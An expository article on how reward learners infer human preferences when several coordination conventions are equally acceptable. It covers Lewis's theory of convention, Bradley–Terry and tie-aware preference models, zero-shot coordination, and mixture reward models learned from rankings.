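# Learning human preferences when several coordination conventions are equally acceptable

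## Coordination problems with several equally good answers

In a coordination problem, two or more agents each choose an action, the result depends on all their choices, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Drivers have little reason to care whether traffic keeps left or right, as long as oncoming drivers follow the same rule. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), the starting point for most later philosophy on the subject, gives eleven such cases. Two people rowing a boat need a common rhythm. When a phone call is cut off, one caller needs to ring back while the other waits. Campers looking for firewood need to walk off in different directions.

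Coordination problems with several equally good answers are difficult for AI systems that infer people's preferences from their choices, because each choice depends on what a person expects others to do as well as on what that person wants. A system that ignores these expectations can mistake a convention for a preference, or blend two conventions into behaviour that doesn't coordinate with anyone's.

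### A handover with two sides

Suppose a person and a robot sit across a workbench from each other and pass tools back and forth. For each tool, both must pick a side of the bench, left or right as the person sees it, and neither can see the other's choice in time to change. If they pick the same side, the tool changes hands and each gets a payoff of 1; otherwise each gets 0. The person does not care which side they use.

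| | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Person goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the robot's. The same table appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), where two friends want to dine together and have two restaurants to choose from.

A joint strategy specifies what each participant does, and its value depends on all of their actions together. The handover has four simple joint strategies, one per cell. Machine-learning papers usually call a joint strategy a joint policy, which *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) defines as the collection of all players' policies. "The robot goes right" is only half of a joint strategy, so it can't be assigned a value until the person's half is specified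 too.

An equilibrium is a joint strategy from which nobody gains by switching alone. Both going right is an equilibrium, because if either the robot or the person switched alone, their payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Both going left is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two mismatches are not equilibria, since either party could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. So the game has two equilibria that involve no randomness, and they have equal payoffs.

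What if each party flips a coin? Both land on left a quarter of the time and on right a quarter of the time, so they succeed in half of all handovers. With n sides to choose from, each party picks any given side with probability 1/n, both pick that same side with probability 1/n², and there are n sides on which they could meet:

n × (1/n²) = 1/n.

If the person and the robot each pick one of ten slots along the bench uniformly at random, nine handovers in ten fail on average. When the person picks uniformly among n slots, the robot's chance of matching is 1/n whatever it does, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Random choice by both is therefore also an equilibrium, though a poor one.

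Expectations let the pair succeed more often than chance. Let p be the robot's probability that the person will go right. Going right earns the robot p on average and going left earns 1 − p, so it should go right whenever p is above one half, which is the threshold Lewis gives for this table. Even in a game this small, coordinating with a person is a different task from imitating their habits. If p is 0.8, a robot that always goes right succeeds 80% of the time, while a robot that copies the person's frequencies, going right on a random 80% of occasions, succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

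The threshold depends on the payoffs. In one of Lewis's variants, an agent that chooses the first option gets 3 if its partner matches and loses 26 if not, while the second option gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The first option has the higher expected payoff only if the agent is more than 90% confident that its partner will choose it too.

The handover is a coordination game, in which participants do well only if their choices fit together. It is a pure one because every successful match is equally good for everyone. (Lewis uses "pure" more loosely, for any game in which the participants' interests coincide perfectly, so one match may be better than another as long as it is better for everyone.) The dropped telephone call is impure if the caller pays, because both people want to talk but each would rather the other rang back. Such conflicts matter, but choosing among equally good matches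 is hard even without them.

### What makes a regularity a convention

People at a bench usually do what they did yesterday rather than flip a coin. Lewis's account explains how such a practice can be a convention without any agreement behind it. In a workshop's convention of passing tools on the right, his five conditions are that everyone passes on the right; everyone expects the others to; everyone has roughly the same preferences over all the possible combinations of actions; each person prefers that everyone pass on the right, provided that at least all but one do; and each would prefer that everyone pass on the left, provided that at least all but one did so. Lewis adds that all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

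The last two conditions matter most here. Each person prefers to keep right only if the others do, and would likewise prefer to keep left if the others kept left. W. V. Quine, in the foreword to Lewis's book, calls "a certain indifference" the keynote of convention. For example, nobody would care if the red light had been chosen to mean "go".

Critics have disputed almost every clause of the definition, and one objection bears directly on learning from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, though they know of no alternative. If Burge is correct, a worker may sincerely report that the right is the correct side for passing tools, and the practice may still be a convention. Asking people whether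 they have a preference or a habit will therefore not always show which it is.

For most purposes, it is enough to define a convention as the equilibrium that a pair or group follows when another would have served as well. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) similarly treats a group's conventions as its choice of equilibrium in a coordination game.

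### Four things that look alike in data

Suppose somebody shows workers in the shop two successful handovers, one on each side, and asks which is better. Each handover gets fifty votes. At least four different situations could have produced this tie, so the tie alone is not enough to conclude that the side does not matter.

Indifference is one person's judgement that two outcomes are equally good. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person is indifferent between A and B when A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a runaway trolley that can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In the handover, the person is indifferent between two *matches*, but cares very much which way the robot goes once their own arm is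 moving.

People who disagree can produce the same fifty-fifty split as people who are indifferent. Half the workers may firmly want the left and half the right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. A robot that treated the pooled split as indifference would serve half the workers badly.

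A third possibility is that people cannot compare the options. In another of Flanigan and Si's trolley cases, the choice is between one's own mother and a thousand strangers. Nobody would call those outcomes equally good in the way the sandwich and the bag are, yet a person may be unable to rank them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers to a comparison: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Its usual example is a conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving.

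Adding a small bonus to one option helps to distinguish indifference from inability to compare. If a person finds left and right exactly equal, a small bonus for choosing left should make them prefer it, given ordinary consistency between preference and indifference. But in a hard dilemma involving a thousand strangers, adding one more stranger leaves the person as stuck as before. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice*, a 2022 paper in economic theory, studies the same distinction for people whose choices vary at random, and finds that indifference is easier to characterise than inability to compare.

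Last, a person may have a real preference that is too small to notice or report. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the one before. No drinker can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they judge each pair equal. But a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, a worker at the bench might not notice a slightly awkward reach in one handover, but have a sore shoulder after a thousand. Xing (2026) makes a related point about human feedback in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, that a weak preference signal may mean the difference was hard to detect under limited attention, rather than that the person was indifferent.

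The usual way of collecting comparisons makes this problem worse because it often forces people to pick one option. A "tie" button only partly helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and finds that ties are more common between closely matched models. The median tie rate rose to 21.1% where the decisive votes were nearly even. Ties therefore carry information about closeness, but they do not show whether the voter saw two equally good answers, two answers good in incomparable ways, or a difference too small to bother with.

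### How a reward learner works, in outline

A reward learner is a system that uses people's comparisons, rankings or behaviour to estimate how good outcomes are. Engineers build such systems because writing the scores by hand is difficult and a badly chosen score can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Almost anything a person does can be evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off as choices that reveal, often implicitly, what the person wants.

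The learner first assumes a rule linking hidden scores to visible choices, typically that people choose higher-scoring options more often. It then adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are probable under that rule. The resulting scoring function is the reward model. Finally, a training procedure searches for behaviour that earns a high score under this model. Chatbots can learn this way from human ratings, and robots from human demonstrations.

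The first step rarely has a unique answer. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when a system learns from demonstrations, several distinct reward functions may explain the same expert behaviour. Suppose the robot at the workbench watches the person pass twenty tools to a colleague, all on the right. One reward function that fits gives 1 for any successful handover on the right and 0 for everything else. Another gives 1 for any successful handover on either side. The two agree on all twenty recorded cases. But if a new colleague works on the left, the first function scores every handover on that side as a failure, while the second still gives 1 to each successful one.

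### What the reward leaves open

Suppose the learner gets this right and recovers the true scores exactly. It still does not know where to put its arm.

Experiments with artificial agents show the gap clearly, because in many of them the designers supply the correct reward from the start. Self-play is training in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. Cross-play is a test in which agents trained separately are paired with each other. At the workbench, self-play would teach a robot and its copy to meet on one side every time, for a perfect score of 1. Which side is an accident of the training run. Pair robots from different runs and they meet half the time, or 1/n of the time with n sides. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the same thing with robots that swerve to avoid each other: each run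 settles on left or right at random, and robots from different runs crash half the time. ("Zero-shot coordination" means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without joint training.)

Larger tasks leave more room for a pair to settle on an arbitrary convention. In a game that Hu and Sadigh designed, Alice can see which of five balls carry a reward, but Bob cannot. Alice may only call out a number from 1 to 5, and Bob then picks up a ball or quits. Any of the 120 one-to-one assignments of numbers to balls would serve a trained pair equally well, including the obvious one, in which "three" means ball three.

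Agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Overcooked V2, a benchmark built on a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents from plain self-play averaged 172 points with their own training partners and 36 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm. On another layout, the averages were 145 and −81. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote policies as computer code, with instructions to suit unfamiliar partners. On the first layout, these policies scored 198 with their own partners and 191 across runs. Chirra and colleagues add that success with agents from other runs of the same method is necessary for coordinating with strangers but does not guarantee it. This caution applies to human partners too, since they differ from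 agents trained in another run.

A fall in score after a change of partner also reveals little about what the convention was. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, tried to measure conventions directly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other restricted hints. They calculated how often each play should fail if hints meant only what they literally state. In 425 games from a public online platform, human players of all skill levels failed about 26 percentage points less often than that. Fukushima and Puphal attribute most of this gap to conventions, though a partner who just hints at playable cards would produce some of it too. The extra meanings that conventions give to hints are not in Hanabi's rules or scoring.

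The central difficulty is that a reward function ranks joint strategies, and in a coordination problem several of them tie for best. To choose among them, the robot needs p, the probability that its partner will go right, which depends on the partner's expectations and is not in the payoff table. Asking the partner to compare both going left with both going right will not reveal p, because an indifferent partner will keep answering that they are equal. Reasoning about the partner is not enough either. The partner's choice depends on what they expect the robot to do, which depends on what they think the robot expects of them, and nothing in the payoffs ends this regress at left or at right. People often escape it because one option, called a focal point, stands out to everyone.

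Researchers have four broad answers to this problem. An AI system can keep several modes in its reward model, storing "everyone left" and "everyone right" as separate peaks or components without averaging them. It can infer the convention already in use, as Lerer and Peysakhovich do by giving an agent a small sample of the group's behaviour during training. It can avoid arbitrary conventions by seeking a strategy that separately trained partners would also reach without relying on accidental tie-breaks. Treutlein and colleagues describe this as the aim of zero-shot coordination. Or it can propose a convention, telling the person "I'll use the right" before either of them passes a tool across the bench, and let them object.

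## What a reward learner sees when a person is indifferent

Suppose the robot's designers ask an indifferent worker to compare recordings of a left-hand and a right-hand handover. The form has only two buttons, and the worker clicks "right". Reward learning usually uses the Bradley–Terry model to interpret that click. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

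### The Bradley–Terry model

If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outcomes, the model gives the probability that a person picks a as

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 4 predicts that people pick the better outcome 98% of the time, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 0 predicts an even split.

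The Bradley–Terry model gives a click for "right" a higher probability the further the right-hand handover's score is above the left's. Training on that click therefore raises the right-hand score relative to the left, and only a click for "left" reverses the change. The model can represent indifference, but only as an average over many answers, because no single answer means "equal". Each forced choice on a tie also adds noise.

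The noise can be large. If ten indifferent workers each click at random, there is about a one-in-three chance of a seven–three split or a more uneven one. The best-fitting gap for a seven–three split is log(7/3), or about 0.85, which represents a sizeable preference even though the workers have none.

A reward learner also rarely gets ten judgements of the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 chatbots had each taken part in more than 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, people typically compare each response with another only once. The learner therefore has to rely on features that many responses share, so that random clicks on similar ties cancel out.

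In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator adds a personal bias to the true scores and then chooses without randomness. The biases follow a particular bell-shaped distribution across annotators. An even split then means that half the annotators favor each option, though the same formula fits a crowd in which each person flips a coin.

### Giving ties their own probability

Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry, one by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) and the other by Roger Davidson (1970), treat a tie as a third possible answer. Both are easier to read with λ = exp(r), so that Bradley–Terry becomes λa/(λa + λb).

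The Rao–Kupper model has a parameter ν of at least 1:

P(a beats b) = λa / (λa + νλb)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λaλb / ((λa + νλb)(λb + νλa)).

The reasoning behind it is that judges perceive the gap between two items with some error, and declare a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, log ν. The Davidson model has a parameter ν of at least 0:

P(a beats b) = λa / (λa + λb + 2ν√(λaλb))

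P(tie) = 2ν√(λaλb) / (λa + λb + 2ν√(λaλb)).

Davidson's model keeps the two win probabilities in the ratio λa to λb, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. When ν = 1 in the first model or ν = 0 in the second, the tie probability is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

For equally good items, λa = λb, and the λs cancel. Rao–Kupper then gives each item a win probability of 1/(1 + ν) and a tie probability of (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). At ν = 3 these are a quarter, a quarter and a half. Davidson gives each item 1/(2 + 2ν) and a tie ν/(1 + ν), which at ν = 1 are again a quarter, a quarter and a half. (Some versions of Davidson's formula drop the factor of 2, and the matching value is then 2.)

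The two models agree about exact ties at these settings, but differ about near ones:

| Gap in reward | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) | Chance of a tie, Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

The values 3 and 1 come from *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that evenly matched items tie half the time. That is a modelling choice, and a worker who has no preference might press "equal" every time. Even so, a tie button helps to distinguish indifference from disagreement, because evenly divided workers should press it rarely and indifferent workers often.

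### What researchers found when they trained on ties

Interest in these old models revived in 2024, when two groups applied them to language models. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked what goes wrong when people's preferences follow Rao–Kupper but they aren't allowed to report a tie. They assumed that people break ties at random. With ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, the better answer wins outright 47.5% of the time and gets half of the 41.5% that would have been ties, for a total of about 68%. Under Bradley–Terry, 68% corresponds to a gap of only 0.77. Liu and colleagues proved that, under their assumption and with unlimited data, forced choice always shrinks a real preference towards zero, by at most log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or about 0.51 here, and leaves a gap of zero, which represents indifference, unchanged.

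Their experiments were less direct because they had no large set of human comparisons with ties. Instead, they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, to mark the equally good pairs in a public dataset of over 160,000 comparisons. Llama marked 847 pairs and Qwen marked 3,553, about four times as many, so the two models disagreed about what counts as a tie. As the share of ties in the training data grew, models trained with a tie term more often beat models trained without one.

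Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation task, they sampled 32 translations and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear pair, and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary training, with the marginally better translation labelled the winner, made translations worse, but adding them with a Rao–Kupper or Davidson tie term did not.

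When Chen and colleagues tested models trained only on clear pairs, the models mostly assigned tied pairs preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. In one setting, a classifier built on such a model recognised 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. Training on ties as well and adding a Rao–Kupper term changed these figures to 75% and 72%. Developers often discard ties as uninformative, but this result suggests that a learner which never sees a tie may infer strong preferences where there are none. The ties were defined by an automatic metric, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method captures human indifference.

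*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test for the same problem. It uses 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between the two groups has to exceed the spread among the correct answers. The top models listed scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this test. The model with the best overall average scored 81, so a good overall score did not guarantee even treatment of equally valid answers.

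*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether rating systems should treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally able, as they usually do. It studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 1–3% in relative terms. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the two ratings made little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, however, found more draws between closely matched models. It measured closeness by the split of decisive votes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

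The finding is less damaging for a reward learner than it sounds, because a reward model is supposed to score answers, not the ability of the chatbots that wrote them. A draw on an easy question is poor evidence that two chatbots are equally able, but it is reasonable evidence that their answers to that question were equally good.

Papers from 2026 handle ties in different ways. *Before the Action* (2026) uses a Davidson model to rank language models from the verdicts of an AI judge that can declare a tie. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, trains Bradley–Terry reward models on labels that allow only a winner and a loser. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) evaluates its method on RewardBench 2 but leaves out the 102 tie prompts because they don't fit its setup.

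### Models that output a distribution over reward

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each answer's single score with a probability distribution over the ratings on a fixed scale. The probability that people prefer one answer to another is then the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the ratings follow a particular single-peaked curve. The new model's distributions can have several peaks, which is useful when annotators disagree. The model beat earlier reward models by 2.9–7.4% on standard benchmarks.

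The model still trains on chosen and rejected pairs, with no tie outcome. The training formula counts only cases where one rating is strictly higher than the other. If the model put all its weight on the same rating for both handovers, it would give probability zero to whichever answer the person clicked. Training therefore pushes the two distributions to spread out or move apart, so the model can't keep the most natural representation of indifference, in which both outcomes have the same definite rating.

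A spread-out distribution may also come from "hidden context" rather than indifference. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's input. In a coordination problem, it is often the partner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the spread to detect it. They trained a model on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model's input did not include which criterion each rater had used. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. They also proved that no method that uses only comparisons with hidden context can always recover the average utility, even with unlimited data.

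### How a convention passes for a preference

In the workshop example, suppose the designers record which way the worker reaches instead of asking about finished handovers. The worker values a successful handover at 1 on either side and a failed one at 0. From experience, the worker expects the partner to go right with probability 0.9. Reaching right is therefore worth 0.9 on average, and reaching left is worth 0.1.

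Assume that the worker chooses by a softmax, the Bradley–Terry rule with a temperature that sets how closely choices follow values. At a temperature of 0.2, the log-odds of reaching right are

(0.9 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 4,

so the worker reaches right about 98% of the time. A learner that knows the temperature but ignores the partner reverses the calculation. It multiplies the log-odds of 4 by 0.2 and concludes that right is worth 0.8 more than left. The true gap is zero.

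Unlike the noise of a forced choice, this error does not shrink with more data. A thousand more handovers would only make the learner's estimate of a 0.8 gap more precise. In an otherwise identical workshop where people expect the left with probability 0.9, the same learner would find a gap of 0.8 in the other direction. In both workshops, the learner records people's confidence about what others will do as a preference for one side.

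The mistake matters when a new partner works on the left or when the bench changes. Suppose somebody rearranges the bench so that left-hand handovers save effort worth 0.3. Everyone would gain by switching together, but switching scores worse under the learned reward, which includes a loss of 0.8 for leaving the right.

Could the learner avoid the error by allowing for the partner? Let V(right) and V(left) be the worker's values for a match on each side, and p the probability they give to the partner going right. The recorded choices fix only one quantity:

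p × V(right) − (1 − p) × V(left) = 0.8.

Many combinations satisfy this. The worker may value a match on either side at 1, with p = 0.9, or be certain the partner will go right and value a right-hand match at 0.8. They may also think the partner is equally likely to go either way and value a right-hand match at 1.8 and a left-hand one at 0.2. A reward learner can't distinguish these cases using choices from a single workshop, where p stays the same.

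A distribution over reward doesn't solve this either. If the designers pool data from right-hand and left-hand workshops, the answers conflict, and a model like that of Siththaranjan and colleagues might detect that something is missing. Within a single workshop, everybody holds the same expectation, so the answers agree and there is no unexplained variation to detect. A convention looks more like a unanimous preference as it becomes better established.

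*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a closely related problem, in which people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour and choose based partly on what they think will happen after each clip ends. In one simulation, two people both want a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, but they choose differently between the same clips because one wrongly believes the robot can pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. A learner that ignores beliefs, or assumes they are correct, can attribute this difference to different goals. Marklund and Van Roy's learner jointly estimates the reward within a clip and the value the person expects afterwards, and it recovered the same goal from both people. A record of the worker's arm starting to move right is, in effect, a clip that ends before the partner's arm appears.

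### Data that would separate the two readings

To separate habit from taste, the learner needs situations in which the two predict different choices. Compare the worker who values both sides at 1 with another who has a real preference, and values a right-hand match at 1 but a left-hand match at only 0.2. Keeping the temperature at 0.2, the softmax gives these chances of choosing right:

| What the learner observes | Both sides worth 1 | Right worth 1, left worth 0.2 |
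|---|---|---|
| Reaches, with a partner expected on the right (p = 0.9) | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Answers, comparing "both go right" with "both go left" | 50% | 98.2% |
| Reaches, with a partner expected on the left (p = 0.1) | 1.8% | 40% |

Ordinary observation, in the first row, barely distinguishes the two workers. In the second row, the worker compares whole joint outcomes. Both recordings show the complete handover, so the worker doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. Marklund and Van Roy similarly note that when clips end in the same state, expectations about the future cancel out and the choice reflects only the reward. In this comparison, a single answer of "left" favours the first reading by about 28 to 1, while it takes five answers of "right" in a row to favour the second reading as strongly.

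Answering questions takes people's time, and the number of possible questions grows quickly. With two sides there is one pair of successful handovers to compare, but with ten slots along the bench there are 45. Studies with real participants can ask only a few. *CRED* (2026), which designs informative comparisons for robots, asked each participant six per task and limited the number of conditions to avoid fatigue. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked ten per task and showed the robot's movements in simulation, because arbitrary movements are unsafe on a real robot. In longer tasks, a recording may have to stop before the outcome is clear, and people's answers then depend again on what they expect to happen. When clips ended in different states, Marklund and Van Roy's learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to estimate the reward well, even in its small grid.

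Joint comparisons also depend on how people break ties. The 50% in the table assumes, as Liu and colleagues did, that people break them at random. A worker who finds the two handovers equally good may instead click "right" every time because that is how the shop does it, so the convention influences the answers again. One remedy is to use the small bonus here too, because a few seconds saved on the left should sway an indifferent worker but not one who strongly prefers the right.

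An explicit tie option is a simpler remedy. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) includes an "About Equal" answer in its model of how people respond to a robot's questions. In simulations in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), using those answers rather than discarding them improved learning in three of four robot tasks and made little difference in the fourth. For the two workers in the table, suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to both readings. A forced choice between the joint outcomes then yields about 0.26 bits of information on average. Adding a tie button, with Rao–Kupper answers at ν = 3, raises this to about 0.42 bits.

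A tie button is easy to add, but ties are harder to interpret. The learner must estimate how readily each person declares a tie, and a tie can still mean that the options were hard to compare or that the worker was in a hurry. Rankings can also be less accurate if the learner keeps using a model that doesn't account for ties. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons were draws, and needed many more observations to stabilize.

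The learner also has to ask the right question. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, which favours those where the robot is unsure of the answer but the person is not. They subtract a penalty for each question, and the robot stops asking when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Choosing questions this way spares people from comparing two nearly identical movements, but it also steers the robot away from pairs it already expects to be equal, so it may rarely collect a tie. The robot would ask about left and right only if one of the hypotheses it was trying to distinguish were that the choice is just a convention.

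In the last row of the table, the learner watches the same person with a partner who follows another convention, and doesn't need to ask any questions. The worker who values both sides equally almost completely stops reaching right once they expect the partner on the left, while the one with a real preference still reaches right 40% of the time. Methods that model the partner's convention can learn from this variation.

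This experiment causes failed handovers, because people need time to change their expectations. If the worker's 0.9 comes from ten remembered handovers, nine on the right and one on the left, they must see nine more on the left before left becomes the more likely side. Until then they keep reaching right, and a learner that checks too early will mistake slow adjustment for a preference. A few dropped tools may be acceptable, but the same experiment would be too dangerous with oncoming traffic. The learner could instead study people who have already moved between workshops, provided that they didn't choose the new workshop because they liked its side of the bench.

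## The case for a reward model that keeps several modes

A learner can ask the right questions, find that handovers on the left and right are equally good, and still store that finding in a way that makes the robot fail. Suppose it records the left end of the bench as −1 and the right end as +1, then averages the successful handovers. The average is 0, so the robot holds the tool out over the middle of the bench, where nobody is reaching.

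Robots that learn by copying demonstrations can make this mistake. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that training with squared error teaches a robot the mean of the demonstrated actions, which usually matches none of them. For example, a robot arm may be able to reach a point with its elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. A robot that learns only one elbow position avoids this error but has no alternative when an obstacle blocks that position.

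A reward model with several modes avoids both problems, because the robot can aim for one acceptable answer without losing the others. If a crate blocks the right side of the bench, a robot whose model has both a left-hand and a right-hand mode can switch to the left instead of learning the task again.

Extra modes help only where people accept several distinct answers. Datres and colleagues found little sign of this in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression was competitive. But pure coordination problems have several best answers by definition.

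### Learning a mixture from rankings

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) developed a way to learn several reward functions from people's rankings. In their main example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of space but holds toys. People disagree about which shelf is best, so a single reward function fitted to everyone's rankings may suit none of them.

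The method assumes that there are M reward functions. Each one scores a trajectory ξ, a complete recorded movement, as a weighted sum of features such as the shelf and the speed:

R_m(ξ) = ω_m · Φ(ξ).

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of features of trajectory ξ, and ω_m is the list of weights in reward function m. The robot shows K trajectories, and a person ranks them from best to worst. The ranking comes from reward function m with probability α_m, but both the function used and this probability are unknown.

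For a person with reward function m, the probability of the ranking ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K is

P_m(ranking) = ∏ᵢ exp(R_m(ξᵢ)) / (exp(R_m(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(R_m(ξ_K))).

This is the Plackett–Luce model. The person picks a favourite from all K trajectories by a softmax, then a favourite from those left, and so on. With two trajectories it reduces to Bradley–Terry. The mixture adds up the possibilities:

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + α_M P_M(ranking).

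The learner starts with a prior probability distribution over the weights and mixing proportions. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every parameter setting by the probability of that answer under that setting, then rescales. No simple formula describes the result, so Myers and colleagues approximate it with random walks that visit settings roughly in proportion to their probability. They run 100 walks and keep only the last point of each, because a single long walk represented the separate peaks less evenly.

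The learner chooses the next set of trajectories by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues' robot chooses its questions. The banana task had 351 recorded trajectories, which allow about 2.5 trillion sets of six, so the learner searches by swapping one trajectory at a time. It picks the best next set without planning the whole series, so the resulting series isn't guaranteed to be close to the best one.

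### Why pairwise comparisons can miss the modes

Suppose half the answers come from people whose rewards for the top, middle and bottom shelves are 2, 0 and −2, and half from people with the reverse. The first group picks the top shelf over the middle 88% of the time and the second group 12%, for an average of 50%. Every other pair also averages 50%. A crowd of people indifferent between the shelves would produce the same averages, so no number of anonymous pairwise answers can distinguish the two crowds.

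Rankings can distinguish an indifferent crowd from a divided one. The middle shelf comes first in a third of the indifferent crowd's rankings but in only 12% of the divided crowd's, because each group within the divided crowd prefers one of the other shelves. If the data recorded who gave each answer, the learner could also check whether individuals were consistent. Myers and colleagues decided against sorting the data by person because this leaves little data for each one, and because a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

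People must rank enough items for the mixture to be identifiable, meaning that no other mixture predicts the same distribution of rankings (apart from renumbering the components). In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that mixtures of M components can be unidentifiable when people rank 2M − 1 items or fewer. For two components, three items can therefore be too few, and they proved that four are enough.

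For more components, they proved a weaker property, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as these make up a vanishingly small share of the possible parameters. It holds for rankings of at least six items when

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. Six items give 2! = 2, enough for two modes, and eight give 3! = 6. Myers and colleagues extended the result to a robot that draws each set of K trajectories from a larger pool.

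The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the four-item result shows. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) also arrives at four items for two components, by counting solutions of polynomial equations. People may not need to rank every item. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), either top-three lists or top-two lists combined with pairwise choices are enough for two components and four or more items.

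Ignoring the problem can lead to false conclusions about people. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. With so few candidates, a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

### The LunarLander and Fetch experiments

Myers and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft game, and on a real Fetch robot with the banana and shelves. They first simulated 100 pairs of people, each pair with two random reward functions, and collected rankings of six trajectories. Over 15 rankings, a two-reward model's error fell, while a single-reward model's typical error stayed roughly constant. In further LunarLander simulations, choosing informative questions instead of random ones cut the data needed by about 35%.

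In the LunarLander user study, 24 participants ranked trajectories under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random between rankings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and was hidden from the learner. With informative questions, the learner needed 9 or 10 rankings to match its performance with 15 random ones. For the banana task, 26 people in 13 pairs ranked video clips of the robot, and informative questions saved about 10%.

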